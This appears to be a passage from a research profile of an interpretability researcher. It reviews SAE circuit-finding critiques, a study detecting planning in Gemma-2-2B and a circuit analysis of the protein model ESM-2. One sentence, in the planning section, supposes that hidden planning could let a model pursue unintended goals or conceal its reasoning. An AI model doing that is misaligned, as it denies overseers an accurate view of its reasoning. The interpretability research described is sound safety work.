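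Another reader pointed out that the post did not cite *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, which had already found circuits by learning masks over the edges between a model's components. That paper also argued, much as the post did, that ACDC is too slow for models with billions of parameters and that fast linear estimates often give less faithful circuits. The reader concluded that the post's real novelty was applying masks to SAE latents. The team thanked the reader for the citation and did not dispute this, but they thought they were the first to try circuit discovery with only a few SAEs.

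The same reader noted that the post never compared four SAEs with a denser set. The team agreed and said they planned to test different numbers and placements of SAEs. Without that comparison, the small circuits could result from the masks, the wide spacing, or both.

Wide spacing also hides intermediate steps. The reader gave the extreme example of a single SAE on the last layer, which could reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly and reveal almost nothing about how the model got there. Caples and colleagues accepted that their circuits show which representations matter but not when or how the model computes them. They argued that it is still useful to know what the model represents at a few bottlenecks and how that changes between them. The diagrams in the post don't show the intermediate steps either, because the method doesn't find edges. The lines between latents only show the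 direction in which attention can move information.

They proposed a remedy called layer output buffer SAEs. They would train an SAE on the difference between the residual stream at layers 10 and 20, instead of on the whole residual stream at layer 20. The SAE would then need no latent for a name that passes through those layers unchanged. Other researchers have used a related method, training SAEs on the error left after linearly predicting a later activation from an earlier one.

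Matt Levinson, who was moving into AI safety from elsewhere in machine learning, raised the problem of interactions between latents in a comment. He compared the mask to lasso regression, which penalises the size of coefficients to keep only a few variables. Lasso tends to keep one variable from a group that works together, and it can miss the group entirely if the variables matter only in combination. The standard remedy is a second penalty that spreads weight across the group, but Levinson thought it would be a poor fit here because it works against having a small circuit. The authors did not reply.

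Levinson's objection seems to conflict with the team's main argument for masks, that they account for how latents work together, but both are partly right. Scoring latents one at a time can, at worst, discard both of two interchangeable latents. Training the mask values together should keep one of them, so the circuit would work. But the circuit would still be an incomplete account of the model, and which latent was kept might be arbitrary. Pairs of latents that matter only in combination are less likely to be missed at the start of training, when every latent is partly on, than later, when one of the pair may already be off.

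The last objection concerned a bug, found by a reader who had reused the team's code. The code computed average activations incorrectly, dividing by the current batch number instead of the number of prompts so far, which gave later prompts too much weight. With 40 batches of 16 prompts, the setting in the code the reader quoted, the last batch supplies about a third of the average instead of one fortieth. In the reader's simulation, the errors were centred on zero but clearly larger than normal sampling error. These averages stand in for every latent outside the circuit, so the bug could have affected all the faithfulness scores. The reader did not know by how much, and the authors did not reply to this comment either.

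### Scalable circuit finding since 2025

Caples and colleagues thought their approach could extend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They had tried it only on short prompts with a fixed template, and on a more natural task they could not use a separate mask and average for each position. They suggested training a second component to identify each token's role, which was the idea the otherwise critical reader liked best. Nainani's CV links to the post but lists no paper from the project.

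Research from 2026 suggests that the interaction problem also occurs in methods that don't use masks. Makou and colleagues' ACDC circuits may have differed despite a shared mechanism because the search picked arbitrarily among interchangeable parts. Rai and colleagues had the opposite problem, since the joint circuit they extracted contained two mechanisms. The main result in Gemma, high faithfulness with few latents, can't rule out either problem.

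In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now favoured work that researchers can test on concrete safety-related tasks. He cited a case at Anthropic in which simple steering of a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. The dictionary bug partly meets the team's standard, because the circuit led to a prediction about behaviour that anyone can check. A fuller test would compare circuit analysis with a quicker approach, such as having a programmer spend an hour trying unusual dictionaries.

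## Planning, proteins and work at NVIDIA, 2024 to 2026

In August 2025, three months after finishing his master's degree, Nainani released two papers that again built circuits from SAE latents. The first is about whether a small language model chooses words in advance, and the second is about how a protein model determines which parts of a protein touch. His CV lists both under the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Both papers score latents with integrated gradients, which had performed worse than learned masks in the Gemma 9B report.

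### A test for planning

A language model writes one token at a time, but it could choose a later word in advance and write towards it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found signs of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit".

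In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this example into a test for any task. His coauthors were Connor Watts of Queen Mary University of London; Sankaran Vaidyanathan, who had worked with Nainani on the IOI circuit; and two independent researchers, Andre Assis and Alice Rigg. They were motivated partly by safety, because hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning.

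Under their definition, a model is planning for a later token if some latent meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** Each latent adds its own fixed vector to the model's activations. Multiplying that vector by the matrix that produces the model's logits shows which tokens the latent promotes. The later token must be near the top of this list, in the top ten in the published examples.
- **Precursor influence.** The researcher suppresses the latent at an earlier position and lets the model continue writing. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the later token must change, and the later token must disappear from the output.

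To suppress a latent, they replace the activation with

activation − α × (the latent's vector)

where α sets the strength. If a latent promotes the later token but has an effect only just before that token appears, they call it improvisation.

Their clearest example is a request to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, writes

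`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so the "1" selects the second item in each pair, the mark. The model wrote a comma after `marks`, though it could have closed the bracket there and still written valid code. A latent that promotes "1" above every other token is active at `sorted`, three tokens before the comma and eleven before the "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the latents for "1", the model closed the bracket and ended the function. The resulting code sorts by subject name and fails the task's tests.

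This meets both criteria, but the last two conditions of precursor influence add little here. Once the bracket closes, the rest of the line has to change and the "1" is no longer needed, so the evidence is mainly the lost comma. The latent is also in the model's first layer, where the model can have done little to combine `sorted` with the rest of the request. It may therefore reflect a general association between sorting and "1" rather than a decision about this list. The paper reports no control that subtracts an unrelated vector of the same size, which would show whether any such disturbance makes the model close the bracket.

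Testing every latent separately would be far too slow, since 26 layers, 16,384 latents per layer and a 100-token prompt would require about 43 million tests (the paper gives a tenth of that, apparently by mistake). Nainani and colleagues therefore start with a circuit for the next token, which leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of latent and position. They keep those that promote a future token and suppress them in groups of about 50.

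### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No latent met both criteria anywhere in the line. The latents that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word, where the circuit also contained latents for speech sounds and for words of compulsion such as "must". Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model improvised the rhyme.

This negative result comes from one prompt and from SAEs that cover only the MLP outputs. The first criterion also tests for a particular word, so a model that stored only the rhyme sound and chose words to fit it could fail.

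For code, they used MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems. The tuned model solves 120, and they analysed the first 60 of those, classifying 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation and leaving 36 unlabelled. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token was already in the prompt, so the model might simply have been attending to it. In others, suppression made the model write nonsense. Because most tasks were unlabelled, 13 out of 24 can't be taken as how often the model plans. The paper also reports that the model can switch between planning and improvising within a task, but doesn't explain how labels for individual tokens become one label for the whole task.

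The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures were spread randomly across the 24 tasks, there would be only about a 1.3% chance that all six were planning tasks, so the difference between the groups is probably real. But Nainani and colleagues had chosen tasks that the tuned model solved, which guaranteed it a perfect score and made the base model look worse by comparison. The planning tasks may also just be harder.

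Nainani and colleagues argue that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. Their best evidence comes from a request for the nth tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The base model has latents that promote the "2" in this formula, but it also has some that promote a minus sign, and it writes a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign latents makes it write the right one. This is more convincing than the sorting example because random damage to a model seldom repairs its answer. In another task, which asks for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, the tuned model plans to sort the digits, while the base model plans towards "max" and fails. The researchers write that the base model still plans "in many cases" but don't give a number.

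### Planning in other models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about small models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported implicit planning in all of them, though it was weaker in the smaller ones. Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda are coauthors, and the work began in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream, as the Gemma 9B project had.

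Their method needs no SAEs. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they took the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding 1.5 times this difference at the end of a new first line made models rhyme with "pain" instead. In a separate test, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line already made that rhyme more likely.

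The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Maar and colleagues looked for a plan to use a family of rhymes, while Nainani and colleagues looked for a plan to use one word. The results also depend on where researchers intervene. All the models responded to an intervention at the last word of the first line, but intervening there is close to changing the word they have to rhyme with. At the line break, where Lindsey's team had found Haiku's plan, the effect was strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found much the same in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information. A two-billion-parameter model with no plan at the line break would fit this pattern.

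In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found behaviour that exposes a weakness in precursor influence. Steering the rhyme features of Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed both the rhyme and the words before it. When Hanna and Ameisen gave models the changed words without the steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The changed words had not committed the models to the new rhyme. Precursor influence requires only that the words before the rhyme change, so it could count this as planning, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models don't plan backward from the rhyme.

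### Contact prediction in a protein model

The second paper is Nainani's master's thesis, written with Watts and with Bryn Marie Reimer, David Jensen and Anna Green at UMass Amherst. It studies ESM-2, Meta's language model for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds, so residues far apart in the chain can end up touching. Contact prediction means working out from the sequence which residues touch. ESM-2 does this with a small added component that turns its internal activity into a probability that each pair of residues touches.

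The experiment builds on an observation by Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They masked a whole protein except for two short segments that touch, then gradually revealed the residues next to the segments. For some proteins, the accuracy of the predicted contacts stayed near chance, then jumped once a few more residues were visible. This jump is well suited to activation patching because two nearly identical inputs produce very different outputs.

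Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, measured the jump with a recovery score:

recovery = (sum of contact probabilities between the segments, masked input) / (the same sum, full sequence)

They chose two proteins that show the jump in the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, for which SAEs were available. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more residues raises recovery from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, a yeast enzyme, revealing four more raises it from 0.06 to 0.86.

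They then ranked every latent at every position by how much recovery would fall if its activation came from the low-scoring run. They kept the top-ranked latent-position pairs, gave all the others their values from the low-scoring run, and looked for the smallest set of kept pairs that preserved 70% of the higher score. They needed 2,401 pairs (0.022% of the total) for MetXA and 1,801 (0.015%) for TOP2.

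These percentages make the circuits look smaller than they are. The SAEs allow only 64 of their 4,096 latents to be active at each position, so more than 98% of the pairs are inactive. The circuits' sizes are about 1.4% and 1% of the number of active pairs, which is still small. The counts also leave out the error nodes that the Gemma 9B team had objected to. In layer 8 of TOP2, the error node alone gave a recovery of 0.59, almost the 0.60 required, so that layer's latents were not analysed.

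### From motifs to domains

To interpret the circuits, Nainani and colleagues found a smaller set of pairs for each layer and examined it by hand. In layer 4 they found motif detectors, which respond to short patterns in the sequence. Most of these patterns are a single amino acid at a fixed distance. One latent is active two positions before an isoleucine. At position 131 of MetXA, it turns on only when the isoleucine at position 133 becomes visible.

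Layers 8 to 16 contain domain detectors. A domain is a conserved stretch of sequence associated with a particular structure or function, and these latents are most active in proteins that share one. In the proposed mechanism, the newly visible residues activate motif detectors, which then help domain detectors recognise the kind of protein. Zhang and colleagues had contrasted a model that stores local motifs with one that stores whole domains, whereas this circuit would use both.

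The team used path patching to test the connection. They gave a motif detector its value from the low-scoring run and recorded the resulting value of a domain detector. In a new high-scoring run, they set only the domain detector to that value and measured the change in recovery. This isolates the part of the motif detector's effect that passes through the domain detector. In MetXA, four motif detectors, including the isoleucine one, affected recovery through a layer-12 latent for MetXA's own domain, the alpha/beta hydrolase fold.

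This shows that domain detectors depend on motif detectors, but "gating" suggests that domain detectors stay off without motif detectors. The strongest link from a labelled motif detector to a labelled domain detector ranks 19th of 1,580 links in MetXA and 34th of 1,064 in TOP2. Much of the effect also remains after the labelled latents are ablated. The last column below gives the recovery lost as a share of the recovery each layer's latents had to add to the error node's to reach the 70% threshold.

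| Protein | Layer | Pairs in the layer's circuit | Labelled pairs | Share lost by ablating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA | 4 | 30 | 10 motif | 35% |
| MetXA | 8 | 11 | 5 domain | 47% |
| MetXA | 12 | 50 | 8 domain | 38% |
| TOP2 | 4 | 29 | 13 motif | 19% |
| TOP2 | 12 | 18 | 5 domain | 31% |
| TOP2 | 16 | 25 | 6 domain | 16% |

Most of the pairs have no label, and in every layer the labelled pairs account for less than half of the effect. In MetXA, detectors for domains the protein isn't known to have, such as WD40, matter more than detectors for its known domains. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model checks related folds against each other. These latents may instead represent something broader than their labels.

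The labels were mostly accurate on other proteins. The team recorded activations on 10,000 proteins and found that every proposed motif detector responded to its assigned pattern. For domain detectors they used AUROC, the probability that a random protein with the domain activates the latent more than a random protein without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 23 domain detectors, 18 scored at least 0.95, with 7 of 10 for MetXA and 11 of 13 for TOP2. The main text gives 10 for TOP2, but the scores in the appendix show 11, which matches the abstract's total of 18.

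A latent can detect a domain very well and still contribute little to contact prediction, so these scores support the labels more than the mechanism. The study covers only two proteins, both chosen because they show the jump, so it is also unclear how often ESM-2 works this way. The authors present the work as case studies and hope to extend it to full sequences and more proteins. They also suggest using cross-layer transcoders, which learn features that can act across several layers. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues used this approach on protein models in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026), noting that earlier methods treated each layer independently.

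In his March 2026 CV, Nainani listed the thesis paper as under review at PNAS, the journal that had published Zhang's study. In September 2026, Green's website and the SAGE Lab at UMass listed it only as an August 2025 preprint, so PNAS had probably not published it by then.

### Chip design at NVIDIA

In the same CV, Nainani gives his job as CAD / AI Engineer at NVIDIA in Santa Clara, California. CAD here means chip-design software. He builds language-model tools that look for the causes of problems in static timing analysis, which checks whether signals will reach each part of a chip in time. He also evaluates how well language models can read, trace paths through and safely edit netlists, which list a chip's components and connections.

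Nainani started at NVIDIA as an intern in May 2024. He built a system of several language-model agents to analyse timing reports, and says it passes 90% of tests that involve more than one report. In an older résumé, he also lists 98% accuracy on single reports and an agent that searches hardware-tool documentation.

The dates of the two jobs overlap in his March 2026 CV, which lists the internship from May to September 2024 and the engineering job from June 2024. In his older résumé, from around the end of 2024, he still called himself an intern and listed no engineering job. The June 2024 start may be a mistake for June 2025, the month after he finished his degree.

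In his CV, Nainani describes his research focus as mechanistic interpretability for protein and language models, with the aim of turning circuits into "scientifically meaningful hypotheses". But none of the NVIDIA work he lists there is interpretability research.
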